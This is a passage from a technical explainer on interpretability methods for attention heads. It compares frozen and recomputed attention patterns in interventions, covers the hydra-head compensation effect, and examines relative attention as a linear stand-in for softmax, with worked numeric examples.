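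Their case studies used large changes. They usually set a group of features to the negative of its original activation, which is twice as large a change as removing it, and they sometimes needed larger multiples to alter the model's answer. For each group in their acronym example, they reported the range of layers where the intervention affected the answer most. A head's real pattern is most likely to differ from the frozen one when the changes are this large, so recomputing the patterns would be most informative in these experiments.

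In the acronym example, the model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has very little influence on this answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly by affecting attention patterns. If they are right, suppressing the features for "National" should affect the answer more when the patterns are recomputed than when they are frozen. The same comparison over all 20 prompts would show how far the correlation of 0.72 changes when the patterns are recomputed.

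### Letting attention respond, with other heads frozen

A researcher can isolate the pattern term by changing only the input to the attention scores and leaving the values alone. This change would have no effect if the pattern were frozen, so any effect comes from changes in the attention weights. Kamath and colleagues used this design to test the explanations they got from QK attribution.

In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to give the opposite of "petit" ("small") in French, and it answered "grand". Kamath and colleagues suppressed features for "opposite" on the query side of the heads that connected the two ideas. The model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict near-synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. An experiment that kept the attention patterns frozen would have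 missed both effects.

If attention patterns aren't frozen, an intervention on some heads can also change the patterns of others. Kamath and colleagues think this "hydra head" effect explains their Aunt Sally result, in which freezing the patterns of the other heads more than halved the number of heads they had to steer.

Suppose, for example, that the steered heads add 2.0 to the logit for "Sally", and that later heads begin to add 1.5 when the steered heads stop. The intervention lowers the logit by 0.5 with all patterns free, but by 2.0 with the later heads' patterns frozen. The 2.0 is what the steered heads contribute on the original prompt, and the 0.5 is the drop to expect in the real model without them. A researcher who reports only the 2.0 may overstate how much the model depends on those heads.

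Freezing the other heads' patterns only prevents them from changing where they attend. A head that already attended to "Sally" before the intervention keeps copying from there. Redundancy among such heads would therefore survive the freezing, so it can't explain why freezing halved the number of heads needed. The halving points to heads that changed their patterns, as Kamath and colleagues suggest. But it was observed on one prompt, and they leave a closer study of the cause to future work. One could test the explanation directly by measuring how much weight the unsteered heads put on "Sally" before and after the steering.

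For the procedure above, this means running the later layers twice after the change, once with their patterns frozen and once with them free. If the results differ a lot, the change is altering the patterns of later heads, and a low error at the head under study doesn't make the frozen network reliable.

### A linear stand-in for softmax

Another approach keeps the analysis linear but replaces the softmax with a quantity that still reflects why one token won the attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. Their stand-in, called relative attention, is the token's attention score minus the average score of the other tokens. For token t at a position that can see n tokens,

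`c_t = s_t − (1/(n−1)) Σ_{j≠t} s_j`

Relative attention is a weighted sum of scores, so it splits exactly into contributions from different parts of the network, but an attention weight can't be split this way because softmax exponentiates the scores.

A poster on the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, gives the property that ties the stand-in to the real pattern. If a token's attention weight is more than 1/n, its relative attention is positive. The reason is short:

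1. A weight above 1/n means that the token's exponentiated score is above the average exponentiated score.
2. The average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of their average.
3. The token's score is therefore above the average score, and so above the average of the other tokens.

So if an intervention reduces a token's relative attention to zero, its actual weight can be at most 1/n, the weight it would have in a uniform pattern. This bound is probably the basis for the claim that the signals have a provable causal relationship to attention.

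To find the signals, Franco and Crovella use the singular value decomposition of the QK matrix to split each score into a sum of terms. Each term multiplies the destination token's projection onto one direction by the source token's projection onto another. They keep the smallest set of terms that adds up to the total relative attention. They then write the residual stream as the sum of earlier components' outputs and keep the smallest set of components that supplies those terms. Tracing these components back through the network gives a circuit for a single prompt, without a second prompt for comparison.

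Interventions on the signals in the real model supported the result, changing task performance even though the residual stream remained very similar to the original. The circuits performed comparably to the first published circuits for the same tasks. The method also found signals that keep heads attending to a sink. On the indirect object identification task, these signals were in the source token's vector in GPT-2 and in the destination token's vector in Gemma-2 2B, so a check on a sink head should include edits to both vectors.

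Relative attention has a weakness as a stand-in because its simple average counts every rival equally, while softmax depends mostly on the strongest rivals. Suppose a head can see 100 tokens, and the top one scores 12, one rival scores 10 and the other 98 score 0. The top token then has a weight of 0.88 and a relative attention of 11.9.

| Change in scores | Relative attention of the top token | Real weight of the top token |
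|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 0.88 |
| The 98 low scores fall by 1 | 12.9 | 0.88 |
| The rival's score rises by 2 | 11.9 | 0.50 |
| The top token's score falls by 4 | 7.9 | 0.12 |

A component that lowers the scores of the 98 unimportant tokens gets credit even though it does nothing useful, while one that keeps down the score of the one token that seriously competes with the top token gets almost none. In the last row, the top token has already lost most of its weight while its relative attention is still 7.9. Reducing relative attention to zero would remove about three times as much score as is needed to redirect the head.
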